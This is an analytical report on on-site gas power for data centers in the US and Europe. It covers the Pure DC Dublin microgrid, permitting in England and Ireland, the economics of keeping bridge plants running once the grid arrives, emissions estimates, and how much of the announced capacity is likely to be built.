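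Pure DC turned to on-site gas power after it failed to get a grid connection, and the first data center on the campus opened in 2024, before the regulator adopted Ireland's new connection policy. The plant is therefore good evidence that grid constraints lead developers to use gas, unlike Irish plants that developers build to satisfy the policy.

The campus has three buildings designed for 14, 24 and 16 MW, or 54 MW in all. In March 2026, Pure DC (2026) announced a 110 MW microgrid, which it and AVK describe as the first large one at a European data center. Three planned energy centers would generate up to 30 MW each, for a total of 90 MW. The 20 MW of batteries that AVK plans would make up the difference, though neither company explains the total that way.

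A temporary plant with 10 MW of Rolls-Royce engines came first. AVK planned to start six larger engines from the Finnish manufacturer Wärtsilä around September 2026, followed by three more. Each produces 9.8 MW, so three make up one energy center of roughly 30 MW. Pure DC expects the first two centers to be fully operational by the end of 2026.

Six engines can produce 58.8 MW, slightly more than the 54 MW the three buildings need. If one stops, the others can supply only 49 MW, so at full load the site would need another 5 MW from batteries or standby generators. Such shortfalls should be rare, because a new data center can take years to fill. Pritchard gives the example of a site that uses only 1 MW for its first six months. The batteries also let the engines run efficiently while demand is low.

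The engines run mainly on natural gas, and the site is connected to the gas mains. Computer Weekly also mentions liquefied natural gas. If the mains supply fails, the engines can switch to hydrotreated vegetable oil, a renewable diesel substitute, and the site stores enough for 72 hours. Pure DC wants power to be available 99.999% of the time, which allows just over five minutes of outage a year.

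Pure DC bought enough biomethane certificates to match all the natural gas it used in 2025. Biomethane is gas made from organic waste, and the certificates show that a producer put the same amount into a pipeline somewhere. The site's engines still burned whatever gas came through the mains. Matching will get harder as the campus grows, because running 54 MW at full load would take about 1 TWh of gas a year, several times what the 10 MW temporary plant could have burned.

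Pure DC expects the campus to join the grid when capacity becomes available, but gives no date. It then plans to use grid power alongside its own plant. DataCentreNews UK's *Pure Data Centres builds 110MW Dublin microgrid for AI* (2026) also describes the system as designed to run with a longer-term grid connection. The engines should make a grid application easier, because they could count as the generation that Ireland requires from new data centers. They are therefore unlikely to become redundant once the campus is connected.

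The Dublin project took seven years, with most of the construction in the last two or three. Some of that time was due to waiting for a connection and to being the first project of its kind in Ireland, so later projects should be faster. Even so, it suggests that a European site may not match the one to two years a gas engine plant can take in the US.

### Consents in England and Ireland

A developer needs permission both to build a gas plant and to operate it. The table lists the main consents. Some thresholds are based on the electricity a plant can produce, and others on the energy in the fuel it can burn.

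| Consent | England | Ireland |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Above 50 MW of electricity, the government; otherwise the local council | The local council, with a right of appeal to the national planning commission; the largest plants go straight to the commission |
| Air pollution | Permit from the Environment Agency at 50 MW of fuel or more | License from the Environmental Protection Agency at 50 MW of fuel or more |
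| Carbon emissions | Permit under the UK trading scheme above 20 MW of fuel | Permit under the EU trading scheme above 20 MW of fuel |
| Generating electricity | License from Ofgem, unless the plant is exempt | Authorization to build and license to generate from the CRU |

At 40–50% efficiency, 50 MW of fuel produces only 20–25 MW of electricity, so almost any plant large enough to run an AI data center needs the full pollution permit. In England, the 50 MW threshold applies to the combined fuel input of all combustion equipment on a site, including backup generators. Colt had to apply for a permit for a London data center that took its power from the grid, because its emergency generators together exceeded 50 MW of fuel (Colt, 2022).

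The Dublin plant is also well above the pollution threshold. Its nine engines will produce about 88 MW of electricity, which at the same efficiency needs 176–220 MW of fuel.

In England, the local council normally decides on a data center while the government decides on a large gas plant, so a developer combining the two needs approval from each. Since 8 January 2026, the developer has been able to ask ministers to treat the data center as nationally significant too, so that a single application can cover both.

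Quest Park got that status in June 2026, about two months after Questpit requested it, according to *Data Centre Campus, Ampthill Road, Bedford in Central Bedfordshire* (2026) by MHCLG, the government's planning ministry. The decision settled only who would judge the application, and the government had yet to decide whether Questpit could build anything. MHCLG refused to treat the legal duty to consult as already met because Questpit had shown evidence of talks only with the local council and National Gas, so Questpit still had to consult residents and others.

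The government had made a similar decision in March for a campus on a landfill site in Buckinghamshire, according to MHCLG's *Data Centre Campus, Wapseys Wood, Buckinghamshire* (2026). The *Request Document SDC M40 Campus Section 35 Direction* explains that the campus's energy center already needed national consent because it is a large generating station that doesn't run on wind or sunlight.

Other developers may prefer to keep their plants small enough to avoid needing government approval. In Cardiff, Curtis Hall has proposed a temporary 49.9 MW gas plant for a data center campus, just below the threshold for Welsh government approval, according to DCD's *Curtis Hall proposes temporary 49.9MW gas power plant for Cardiff data center*. With 35–43% spare capacity, the plant could supply about 35–37 MW of demand. It would still need a pollution permit because it would burn fuel at a rate of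 100–125 MW.

Gas plants that produce at least 300 MW of heat, or roughly 120–150 MW of electricity, also need an environmental impact assessment under EU and UK rules. The public can comment on the assessment. Authorities decide case by case whether smaller plants need one.

A developer that skips the assessment can lose its planning permission. Campaigners challenged the approval of a data center at Woodlands Park in Buckinghamshire, arguing that the government hadn't properly assessed its effects, including its use of energy and water. In January 2026, nine months after approving the project, the government accepted that a court should quash the decision, Burges Salmon reports. An on-site gas plant gives opponents more to challenge because it adds exhaust fumes and noise.

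### Continental Europe

There is less public evidence of on-site gas on the continent. Vickers writes that developers have built or are planning gas-powered data centers in Ireland and "a handful of other European countries". Pritchard told Computer Weekly that AVK has projects in design in Germany and the Netherlands that resemble the Dublin microgrid, but he didn't name the sites or give their sizes. A supplier's statement like this is weaker evidence than a permit or an equipment order.

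BloombergNEF's count includes about 16 GW outside the US, so the projects it tracked in continental Europe must total less than that.

The price of gas is one likely reason, mainly for companies such as Pure DC that develop sites for others and need a tenant willing to pay for the fuel. At an assumed carbon price of €75 per tonne, emissions from an engine plant supplying a steady 100 MW would add about €30 million a year to the cost.

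The law also makes gas less attractive in some countries. In Spain, most large substations have no room for new demand, but the hourly test in the draft rules would make it hard to pay for a gas plant.

Site size may matter too. The whole Dublin campus is planned at about 110 MW, while Amazon's proposed plant in Texas is almost 70 times as large. A European developer with a 100 MW site needs much less grid capacity, so a flexible connection or batteries are more likely to be enough. But a smaller site is also easier to power with gas engines, so size alone can't explain the difference.

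In Germany, on-site generation can improve an applicant's score for a grid connection, so the AVK projects may be intended more to help get a connection than to replace one.

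## When the grid connection arrives: running on, standby and emissions

Most US developers intend their on-site gas plants as bridge power, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). But gas engines and turbines can run for decades, and according to BloombergNEF, developers are still weighing what to do with them once the grid connection is ready.

Once the grid connection arrives, an owner can keep the on-site gas plant as the main supply, hold it as backup, sell its power to the grid or move the generators elsewhere. Few bridge plants have reached this point, so there is more evidence about what owners plan to do than about what they do.

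### What owners can do with the plant

Once the grid connection arrives, the usual plan is to keep the gas plant as backup, and Colossus 1 in Memphis is the best-known example. Data centers on the grid need backup generators anyway, and a gas plant can replace the usual diesel ones. Many states also have "demand response" programs that pay businesses to use less grid power when the local network is strained (Willkie Farr & Gallagher, 2025). A data center with its own plant can earn some money this way without switching off computers. In Texas, ERCOT can order a large customer to run its backup generators or cut its load during an emergency. This applies if the generators cover at least half the customer's demand, even if they can't export power.

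PJM's independent market monitor has objected to flexible connections, calling it "a regulatory fiction" that data centers will interrupt their operations and so need no new power plants, as Saul (2025) reports in *Flexible Power Accelerates Data-Center Projects, Princeton Says*. A standby plant also helps answer this objection, because the site can switch to its own generators and keep operating.

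There is no clear case yet of a US data center that received a full grid connection and kept gas as its main supply. The closest is Southaven, where xAI started with temporary turbines and now has a permit for a permanent plant. In Britain, Quest Park would still need its plant after its small grid connection arrives. In Dublin, Pure DC plans to use grid power alongside its engines.

More owners may now expect to run their plants permanently. A survey by Bloom Energy found that a third of data centers expect to be fully powered on site by 2030, up from 1% in April 2024, according to Microgrid Knowledge's *For Data Centers, On-Site Power Increasingly Ticks the Right Boxes*. The survey is weak evidence of what will happen, because Bloom sells fuel cells for this purpose and stating an expectation doesn't commit an owner to anything.

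Selling power to the grid is difficult because the owner needs permission to export. That usually means joining the queue of power plants waiting to connect, even if the data center already has its own connection. Latitude Media argues that the wider grid needs this generation, and that other customers get no benefit from a plant that serves one data center. There is no documented case of a former bridge plant that has started selling to the grid. The gas plant in Freestone County, Texas, must return its full output to the grid when ERCOT asks, but it isn't a former bridge plant.

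Machines on trailers are the easiest to move. Elon Musk has bought APR Energy, which runs more than 1 GW of portable turbines, according to Krawczyk in *Data center demand is soaring, and off-grid gas won’t fix the problem*. The owner of such a fleet can send turbines to the next site when the first gets its grid connection, but there is no documented case of a whole plant moving for this reason. Used machines should at least be easy to sell while new ones are scarce.

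### When a bridge becomes permanent

BloombergNEF warns that owners may have an economic incentive to keep temporary plants running long after the grid is available, which would lock in fossil fuel use. This is because once an owner has paid to build a plant, that cost no longer affects the decision to keep running it.

Rabobank estimates that grid power costs less than on-site gas power in the US, so a developer who could get either immediately would choose the grid. But an owner who already has a gas plant saves only the fuel and upkeep by shutting it down, and then has to buy grid power instead.

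The table shows what it costs to keep a piston-engine plant running after the owner has recovered the construction cost. The US column uses Rabobank's gas price of about $4.25 per million BTU. The British columns use a carbon price of €75 per tonne and the same assumed gas prices as the earlier payback table. Upkeep of $15 per MWh is also an assumption.

| Cost per MWh of electricity | US site | British site, gas at $10 | British site, gas at $15 |
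|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | $36 | $85 | $128 |
| Carbon | None | $39 | $39 |
| Upkeep | $15 | $15 | $15 |
| Total | $51 | $139 | $182 |

The average US industrial customer paid $86 per MWh for electricity in 2025, according to the federal data that Rabobank uses. At that price, running the plant saves $35 per MWh, or about $300 million a year for a site that draws a steady 1 GW. The gas price would have to roughly double, to about $8.40 per million BTU, before grid power became cheaper.

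Keeping the machines also means giving up the money from selling them. Suppose a plant with 20% spare capacity cost $2,000 per kW and would sell for half that. At 10%, the lost return on the sale price would be about $14 per MWh, which reduces the saving but doesn't eliminate it.

The terms of the grid contract matter more. The $86 is an average that includes the cost of the wires, which a large customer often has to pay whether or not it uses them. Ohio's tariff, with its 85% minimum payment, has this effect. If more than $35 of the $86 is fixed in this way, the owner saves money by shutting down the engines and using grid power. Ohio introduced its tariff to protect other customers, but it should also make lock-in less likely.

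An owner who pays only the hourly market price for extra grid power would probably switch between the grid and the on-site gas plant. *Techno-Economic Boundary Analysis of Small Modular Reactor Cogeneration for Hyperscale Data Center* (2026) models a data center in Texas with an off-grid combined-cycle plant, using 2023 prices. In 41.9% of hours, ERCOT's day-ahead price was lower than the cost of running the plant. A connected site could have bought from the grid in those hours and burned gas in the rest.

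In Britain, keeping the engines running would save money only if the full price of grid power exceeded about $140–180 per MWh (£105–137 at $1.33 to the pound). The wholesale price alone is unlikely to stay that high at these gas prices, because gas-fired power stations often set it. A station that turns 50% of its fuel into electricity spends $40–49 less per MWh on fuel, carbon and upkeep than the engine plant in the table, assuming the station's upkeep is negligible. So a British owner would keep the engines running only to avoid network charges and levies worth more than that difference. This is possible, but the owner would still pay the fixed part of those charges, and the wholesale price can fall well below the cost of running any gas plant when wind power is plentiful.

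Unlike a grid contract, a contract for the gas plant can give a data center a reason to keep using on-site power after the grid connection arrives. Nebius signed a ten-year agreement for its fuel cells in New Jersey. If the grid could serve the site after four years, Nebius might still have to pay for six more years of on-site power, depending on the terms. Lenders and specialist power companies prefer long contracts, so a developer that borrows to build a temporary plant may have committed to a permanent one before it opens.

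A temporary on-site plant therefore becomes permanent when the owner can avoid most of the grid bill by running it but must pay for the plant either way. That depends largely on contracts the developer signs years before the connection arrives. The owner has another chance to stop when the machines need major work, because that money has not yet been spent. Major work is due after about 7.5 to 10 years for a Jenbacher engine and five or six years for fuel cells.

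### Is the grid cheaper and more reliable?

*Beyond the Grid* (Curcio, 2026) compared nine kinds of on-site power with a grid whose price rises as data centers use more of it, and concluded that "nothing beats the wire". A combined-cycle plant can generate electricity for $47 per MWh, but supplying a whole site this way costs about $114 per MWh, including grid standby charges, compared with $92 for grid power.

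The Texas study found the reverse. Its combined-cycle plant supplied the data center for $55.6 million a year, 26.7% less than the $75.9 million that grid power would cost. This was largely because gas was cheap, averaging $2.63 per million BTU in 2023, well below Rabobank's figure. Few bridge plants would do as well, because most use less efficient machines.

Curcio's result is probably more useful to a developer who hasn't built a plant than to an owner with a working one, because part of the $114 pays for equipment the owner has already bought. The argument that grid power is cheaper is therefore stronger against building a plant than against keeping one.

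On-site gas also loses its speed advantage once the grid is available. The data center then earns the same revenue with either supply, so the owner can choose between them on cost and reliability. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) notes that gas plants are exposed to fuel price changes throughout their lives, though long contracts can cover part of the risk and grid prices also move with gas prices.

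Modo Energy, an energy research firm, estimates that the extra cost of on-site gas power is only 2–6% of a data center's revenue. An owner is unlikely to accept more outages to save so little, so the choice between on-site gas and the grid may depend mainly on reliability.

Troutman Pepper Locke says only the grid has traditionally provided power 99.999% of the time, while a single gas-fired unit is available about 90% of the time. Spare units make up some of the difference. The 100 MW plant described earlier needs 24 engines running and has three spares. If each engine were available 90% of the time and engines failed independently, the plant could carry its full load only about 72% of the time. It would need 13 spares in total to reach 99.999%. If each engine were available 97% of the time, three spares would let the plant carry its full load about 99.2% of the time.

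A grid connection makes the site's power supply much more reliable. If the grid were available 99.9% of the time and the gas plant 99.2%, and their failures were unrelated, the site would lose power only when both failed at once, so it would have power more than 99.999% of the time. This is a good reason to connect to the grid and keep the gas plant, but not to run the plant every day.

### How much the plants would emit

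BloombergNEF estimates that the on-site gas plants announced in the US would emit 345 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year if developers built them all. It also says the plants would increase emissions by the equivalent of 10% of the US power sector's 2025 total. These figures seem inconsistent. US power plants emitted about 1,485 million tonnes that year, according to the federal data in Day and Chediak's article, and 345 million is 23% of that.

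The 10% is almost certainly a net figure. BloombergNEF estimates that the plants would emit 152 million tonnes more than the grid would to supply the same data centers, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Data Centers Turning to Off-Grid Gas Plants* (2026). Those 152 million tonnes are 10.2% of 1,485 million. The other 193 million tonnes is what the grid would have emitted.

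Day and Chediak estimated in August that 126 GW of plants would emit 318 million tonnes a year, equal to about 20% of US power emissions. They assumed that the plants would produce 60% of their maximum output over a year, which implies emissions of 0.48 tonnes per MWh. Their total is gross, meaning it does not subtract the emissions from the grid power that the plants would replace. If those emissions were the same share of the total as in BloombergNEF's estimate, the net increase would be about 140 million tonnes, or 9%. The headline figures of 20% and 10% therefore correspond to increases of almost the same size.

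Gulf News' *AI data centers drive off-grid gas boom, rivaling Mexico’s power capacity* reports that 97 GW of plants tracked by Cleanview would easily emit more than 200 million tonnes a year. Day and Chediak cite regulatory filings that put the combined emissions of Amazon's and Microsoft's plants in west Texas at up to 45 million tonnes. The table shows how much the plants would have to run to produce each total at 0.48 tonnes per MWh.

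| Estimate | Capacity | Emissions per year | Implied output, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| BloombergNEF, November 2026 | 165 GW | 345 million tonnes | 50% |
| Day and Chediak, August 2026 | 126 GW | 318 million tonnes | 60% (stated) |
| Cleanview's projects, August 2026 | 97 GW | More than 200 million tonnes | More than 49% |
| Amazon and Microsoft filings | 10.35 GW | Up to 45 million tonnes | About 100% |

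BloombergNEF's running rate would be 60% if it assumed cleaner machines that emit 0.40 tonnes per MWh. Either rate is reasonable, because a plant with 35–43% more capacity than its site needs would run at 56–59% if the site used 80% of its peak demand on average. The filings give a maximum for the permit, not a forecast. Day and Chediak's upper estimate, that the plants could add a third to US power emissions if they ran at full capacity, is also too high for off-grid sites, because it assumes no machines are kept spare.

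The net figure is less certain than the gross one because it depends on what the grid would have burned. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy* (2026) finds that if demand grows quickly, the grid can't add enough new plants by 2030 and runs existing gas and coal plants harder. In that case, a data center that connects to the grid causes more emissions than the grid average suggests, so the net increase from on-site gas is less than 152 million tonnes. The result for 2035 depends on whether market conditions lead to mostly solar and wind or mostly gas being built.

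Including leaked methane, the main component of natural gas and a strong greenhouse gas, raises the estimate. Hausfather (2026), in *Off-grid data centers have 60-80% higher emissions*, counts both leaks from wells and pipelines and unburned gas from engines. With this methane included, piston engines emit about 740 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent per MWh and simple-cycle turbines about 705 kg, which is 63–80% more than average US grid power. If only carbon dioxide is counted, they emit 31–63% more.

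BloombergNEF's total of 345 million tonnes probably leaves out most methane leaks. If it included them at Hausfather's rates, the plants would be running at only a third of their capacity, which is too low for data centers. Hausfather finds that methane adds 70–190 kg per MWh to the emissions gap between on-site gas and the grid. BloombergNEF's total implies about 720 TWh of electricity a year, so adding methane would raise the net increase in emissions from 152 million tonnes to roughly 200–290 million.

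Emissions also depend on the equipment and the location. Fuel cells and combined-cycle plants emit only 7–10% more than the US grid average, even with methane included. But among planned off-grid sites with known equipment, Hausfather counts 46% using simple-cycle turbines, 34% engines and 14% fuel cells. About 70% of the planned capacity has no identified equipment. Engines and turbines emit 36–95% more than the local grid in six of the seven data center hotspots analyzed. The exception is Cheyenne, Wyoming, where coal generates nearly 60% of the power.

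The highest estimate comes from the Environmental Integrity Project, a US campaign group, which found that emissions from the announced plants could rival Australia's (Wittenberg, 2026, *US data center power plants’ emissions could rival Australia’s, report says*). Like the other estimates, it covers announced plants, many of which will never run. BloombergNEF itself forecasts only 48 GW of on-site gas by 2035 if grid connections don't speed up. Scaled in proportion, that capacity would emit about 100 million tonnes a year, 44 million more than if the same electricity came from the grid. The extra emissions equal 3% of US power emissions in 2025.

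Total emissions depend heavily on how long each plant runs. At BloombergNEF's ratio, a data center that draws a steady 1 GW from its own engines or turbines emits about 1.9 million tonnes a year more than it would on grid power. The extra emissions total 13 million tonnes over seven years and 37 million over 20, or more if the grid gets cleaner in the meantime. Rhodium Group scores the options by their effect on the shift to clean energy, with an ordinary grid connection at zero. Seven years of gas followed by grid power scores −3.3, while permanent gas scores −9.0, even though Rhodium assumes a more efficient plant for permanent gas.

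### Does on-site gas count toward Britain's clean power target?

Julian Leslie of NESO said the growth of data centers running on unabated gas raised "an interesting question" about Britain's clean power goals, according to City AM's *Data centres to consume tenth of global power by 2050*.

If on-site plants count towards the target, a few large ones could determine whether Britain meets it. Suppose the country generates 300 TWh a year, of which 285 TWh is clean, the 95% that the 2030 target requires. A 1 GW campus running entirely on gas would add 8.76 TWh to the total, and the clean share would fall to 92.3%.

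If on-site plants don't count, the same campus would leave the official share at 95%. Burning gas on site could even keep the government closer to its target than connecting the campus to the grid, which would make power stations generate more, partly from gas. That is true even though an engine emits more per MWh than a large gas-fired station.

The target appears to exclude most combined heat and power plants, which use the heat left over from generating electricity. Many on-site plants could be designed this way, because although a data center needs little heating, absorption chillers can use heat from the engines to cool the computers. If such a plant qualified for the exclusion, its output would not count under the target. Excluding it would be easier to defend if it saved a lot of fuel by using its heat than if it added a chiller mainly to qualify.

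The 1 GW campus would have to pay a carbon price on its emissions regardless of this accounting. At 0.45 tonnes per MWh, it would emit about 3.9 million tonnes a year.

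## How much of the announced capacity will be built, and how far grid delay explains it

The emissions from on-site gas and the number of plants that become permanent depend first on how many plants developers build. At least five organizations published totals in 2026, but they counted different things, and their totals ranged from 56 GW to 189 GW.

### The 2026 counts

Bloomberg Government reported BloombergNEF's March count, and EconoTimes reported BloombergNEF's November count. Cleanview's October figures appear in Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review.

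| Count | Date in 2026 | Total | Area | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BloombergNEF | March | About 114 GW | World | 115 projects found in permits, news reports and company announcements |
| BloombergNEF | July | 124 GW | US | Announced on-site gas plants, about 50 GW of them with no timeline |
| BloombergNEF | November | 165 GW | US (181 GW worldwide) | Announced gas plants alongside data centers of all kinds |
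| Global Energy Monitor | Mid-year | 189 GW | US | Plants of 50 MW or more, not yet operating, that will mainly serve data centers |
| Cleanview | October | Over 115 GW | US | More than 100 behind-the-meter gas plants, from announced to operating |
| SemiAnalysis | September | 75 GW | Not stated | Binding equipment orders for behind-the-meter AI computing |

Global Energy Monitor's total of 189 GW is the largest partly because its definition is the widest. It counts any plant built mainly to serve data centers, whether the plant is behind the meter or only "dedicated" to them, so some of the 189 GW may reach data centers through the grid. Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming — maybe* nevertheless describes all of it as on-site capacity.

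BloombergNEF counted 114 GW worldwide in March and 124 GW in the US alone in July, so comparing the two totals understates the growth. Almost 90% of the March projects were in the US. If they made up the same share of capacity, the US had about 103 GW in March, and BloombergNEF's US count rose by some 60% over the next eight months, to 165 GW. Day and Chediak put the August figure at 126 GW in 99 plants, so 39 GW of the increase came in the last three months. Some of it may be older projects that BloombergNEF had only just found.

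Cleanview's count has grown just as quickly. It was 56 GW at 46 data centers at the start of the year, about 90 GW in June, and 97 GW in August, according to an AFP story in New Vision. But BloombergNEF's US total for November is about 50 GW higher than Cleanview's for October. The most likely reason is that BloombergNEF includes proposals at an earlier stage, though neither firm has published a reconciliation of the two totals. Rabobank's figure for May was more than 130 GW, but it covers behind-the-meter power in general and may include plants that don't burn gas.

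BloombergNEF, Cleanview and SemiAnalysis all sell project data, so they benefit when customers think the market is large and hard to follow. Holbrook and colleagues dismiss other analysts' totals as full of "baseless announcements" while advertising their own database, and outsiders can't check the 75 GW figure because only paying clients can see the list of projects. Global Energy Monitor is a nonprofit with no subscription to sell, but it supports the clean energy movement.

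### From announcement to operation

A proposed power plant needs a tenant, permits, equipment and a construction crew, and developers don't always get them in that order. The developer of Homer City, a 4.5 GW project in Pennsylvania, was expecting the first turbines in June 2026 but had not announced a main tenant.

In June, Cleanview found that 60% of the capacity it tracked existed only as announcements or early plans. Another 36% had permits, 1.2% was under construction and 2.2% was operating.

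The lack of a tenant is the most serious gap, because lenders want to see one, and it is probably common. BloombergNEF found that companies that had never built a data center were behind 52 of the 100 largest US projects, which total 87 GW. Experienced developers are also attempting projects much larger than any they have completed. Among those 100 projects, the median ratio of a project's size to its developer's largest completed project rose from 2.1 in early 2015 to 8.7 in late 2025.

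Some permits take only weeks to get, so they screen out fewer weak projects than one might expect. An equipment order is better evidence that a project will be built, although some buyers are speculators without a site. SemiAnalysis counts 75 GW of orders, about 20 GW of which customers placed in the second quarter of 2026. Martos's figures are consistent with this total, since more than half of the 189 GW has no named manufacturer, which leaves less than 95 GW that does.

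Cleanview's June status count had 1.1 GW of power plants under construction, while its forecast for 2027 listed about 7.8 GW. The forecast used a broader definition of "under construction" that included a project once work on the campus buildings had begun, even if no generators had arrived. Project Jupiter made up 2.45 GW of the 7.8 GW, and its buildings still had no power in November.

Cleanview's October figures should also be read with care. They show 4.9 GW operating and 15.8 GW under construction, together about 18% of its total. But when Thomas introduced the firm's new tracker that month, he wrote that operating capacity had nearly doubled since the June report and capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled. Applied to June's published figures, those increases would give only about 4 GW of each. The new tracker probably uses a different method or a revised starting point.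 Martos counted 16.9 GW under construction at mid-year, so 15.8 GW is believable, at least on a broad definition.

Even an operating plant may produce less than its nameplate capacity. BloombergNEF noted that two of the most advanced sites, Stargate Abilene in Texas and Colossus 1, had reported performance problems after starting up, according to Latitude Media.

### What past completion rates suggest

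Historically, about 30% of proposed US gas plants have started operating, Thomas told Axios. *Queued Up*, from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025), found the same rate among gas plants that had asked to connect to the US transmission grid between 2000 and 2019, based on how many were running at the end of 2024.

That 30% is a share of projects. Measured by capacity, only 17% was running, so the plants developers finished were smaller on average than those they abandoned. The headline totals are in gigawatts, so 17% is the better rate to apply to them. At that rate, 28 GW of BloombergNEF's 165 GW would be built, compared with 50 GW at the 30% rate. The difference matters for on-site gas because the plants are large, averaging almost 1.3 GW in BloombergNEF's August count.

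Neither rate comes from plants like these. The laboratory's data exclude behind-the-meter generation. Every plant in the data had to go through grid studies and might face a large bill for upgrades. Off-grid plants avoid both, which should help on-site plants. But an on-site plant depends on a single data center that may never open, while a plant on the grid can sell to many customers. Thomas expects only 20–25% of all planned US gas capacity to operate, partly because so much of it is linked to uncertain data centers.

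A developer also has to apply and usually pay a deposit to join the queue for power plants, but can announce an on-site plant in a press release. Completion rates are much higher for projects that have got further in the queue. Among power plants of all types whose developers signed a connection agreement between 2000 and 2021, 42% of the capacity was running by the end of 2024 and 43% had been withdrawn. The laboratory's July 2026 update still found withdrawal rates above 40% after signing, according to the American Public Power Association.

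Past completion rates are also an uncertain guide to 2030. The plants in the study had at least five years to open, and the typical one completed in 2024 took 55 months from its connection request. At that pace, a plant proposed in November 2026 would open in mid-2031. Engines and fuel cells can be much faster, but developers announced 92% of the capacity in Cleanview's June report after the start of 2025, so few of the projects in it have had time to succeed or fail.

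### A range for 2030

BloombergNEF could find target dates for only 56% of its July total, about 69 GW. It forecasts that US data centers will need even less. Its base case requires 48 GW of on-site gas by 2035 if the grid never connects more than 10 GW of new data centers a year.

The same forecast implies that on-site gas would have to supply roughly 22 GW of US data center demand in 2030. BloombergNEF expects 194 GW of US data centers in 2035. If on-site gas supplies 48 GW of that, the grid would supply the other 146 GW. With grid supply growing by 10 GW a year, the grid would supply 96 GW in 2030, which is 22 GW less than the 118 GW of data centers BloombergNEF expects by then. This assumes that the 48 GW counts only the demand that on-site plants would serve, not spare generators.

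The energy data company Enverus (2026) separately reached almost the same number. It forecasts that behind-the-meter plants will serve 22.5 GW of new US data center demand from 2026 to 2030, about 36% of the 62 GW of new data centers it expects through 2030 (Haubert, 2026). The plants need more capacity than the demand they serve. Across all industrial sites, Enverus expects 31.6 GW of generation to serve 25.5 GW of demand, a margin of 24%. The margin depends on the type of generator, and plants with large turbines need capacity of about 1.5 times the load they serve, according to Nevokshonoff in *Build More, Wait Less*.

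The table compares these forecasts with estimates from completion rates and equipment orders. All figures are nameplate capacity in the US.

| Method | Gas capacity | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Everything operating or under construction in October opens, and nothing else does | 21 GW | 2030 |
| Enverus forecast: 88% of 29.6 GW of industrial gas plants, the data center share | 26 GW | 2030 |
| BloombergNEF forecast with a slow grid: 22 GW of demand plus a 24% margin | 27 GW | 2030 |
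| 17% of 165 GW | 28 GW | No date |
| 20–25% of 165 GW | 33–41 GW | No date |
| The 21 GW in the first row plus 42% of the remaining equipment orders | 44 GW | No date |
| 30% of 165 GW | 50 GW | No date |

The estimate based on equipment orders assumes that all 75 GW is for US sites, that it includes the plants already built or under way, and that ordered equipment reaches operation as often as plants with a signed grid agreement. The last assumption is the weakest, because nobody has yet measured how often on-site plants reach operation.

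A reasonable range for the end of 2030 is 20–45 GW, or about 12–27% of the 165 GW. The lower half is more likely, since the three estimates that give a date fall between 21 and 27 GW. Reaching 45 GW would require adding almost 10 GW a year. By Thomas's comparison, that is close to the average amount of gas capacity of all kinds that the whole country added each year from 2005 to 2024.

The total could still exceed the range. A developer who orders engines in 2028 could be running them by 2030, and today's counts don't include that project. Equipment should also become easier to get. The investment bank Jefferies expects manufacturers that supply on-site data center plants to produce about 46 GW a year by 2030, according to Latitude Media. Cleanview's low case in June was 5 GW operating by the end of 2027. Its tracker had almost reached that level by October 2026, though the apparent change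 in method may account for some of the increase.

The main risk in the other direction is that data centers get built more slowly than forecast. BloombergNEF's forecast applies historical build rates to its list of projects, and Mark Daly, who co-wrote it, told Latitude Media that those rates could be "too generous". By July, 15 state legislatures had considered temporary bans on data centers, and New York had adopted a statewide moratorium of up to a year.

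### Is grid delay the cause?

BloombergNEF attributes the gas plans to grid constraints in the US and Europe and to the large rewards for starting a data center early. Delay alone would not explain why the US has 91% of the proposed capacity, since connections are also slow in Great Britain and much of continental Europe.

The US has 165 GW of the 181 GW of gas proposals, partly because it is building more data centers. In a BloombergNEF scenario based on sales of AI chips, the world adds 325 GW of data centers between 2023 and 2033, and 207 GW of that (64%) is in the US. If gas proposals were spread in the same way, the US would have about 115 GW, so the size of its market does not explain the other 50 GW or so.

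Grid delay is a good explanation for some of the remaining gap, because the rest of the world includes emerging markets where data centers can connect relatively quickly and have less need for their own plants. It does not fit Great Britain, where the average wait is about nine years by Ember's estimate, longer than the worst case in northern Virginia, but the seven secured gas connections would support only about 1–1.3 GW of plants.

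Speculative proposals inflate the US total but don't explain the US lead. Day and Chediak warn of "phantom projects" in BloombergNEF's data. If 44% of the November total has no target date, as in July, and none of those plants gets built, 92 GW would remain in the US. The US would still have 85% of the capacity even if every proposal elsewhere were genuine.

The counts probably miss some European projects, because they are based on public documents and the British gas network Cadent keeps its customers' sites confidential. Even if all 117 cases known to Ofgem became 100 MW plants, and BloombergNEF had missed every one, the plants would add less than 12 GW.

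Cheap gas and lenient rules explain where the plants are better than grid delays do. Five states have 83% of the capacity in Cleanview's June report, which attributes their lead to nearby gas production and rules that favor fast development. Texas has 77 GW of the 189 GW in Martos's count. Pennsylvania sits on a field that supplies 31% of US gas output, and producers there are increasingly trying to sell to nearby data centers.

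High European gas prices may have discouraged landlords, but they don't explain why the richest AI companies haven't built gas plants in Europe. Those companies have more reason to care about whether a pipeline can deliver enough gas soon than about the price.

Holbrook and colleagues consider differences in state permit rules as important as cheap gas in explaining the Texas lead. A 2025 Ohio law allows approval of on-site plants in 45 days without a public hearing. In Wyoming, some developers avoid an 18-month state review by building in existing industrial parks. British and Spanish developers have no comparable shortcut and also face a carbon price and climate rules.

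The timing of the rush to on-site gas, which began in 2025, is the best general evidence that grid delay matters. Cheap gas and lenient permitting can't easily explain the timing, because the US had cheap gas and Texas was permissive long before then. By 2025, however, the queues had grown longer and computing had become more valuable. Requests from large customers in Texas rose from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to about 226 GW in November 2025. Some rules also changed that year, and Cleanview thinks that xAI encouraged imitators by getting Colossus 1 running in about four months in 2024.

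Grid delays in one place may lead developers to build on-site gas plants in another. Northern Virginia has a notoriously long wait for a connection but isn't a center of on-site gas, which doesn't necessarily count against a link between the two. A developer who can't connect there may build a gas plant in Texas instead. The delay in Virginia would then be the reason for building the plant, even though conditions in Texas determined its location.

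The same could be happening between countries. A chip earns roughly as much in Texas as in Essex, so a company has a strong reason to leave a country where it would have to wait. Microsoft dropped the delayed site in Loughton but continued to work with the same developer in the US and elsewhere. If many companies do this, grid delay in Europe reduces the number of gas plants there and increases the number in America.

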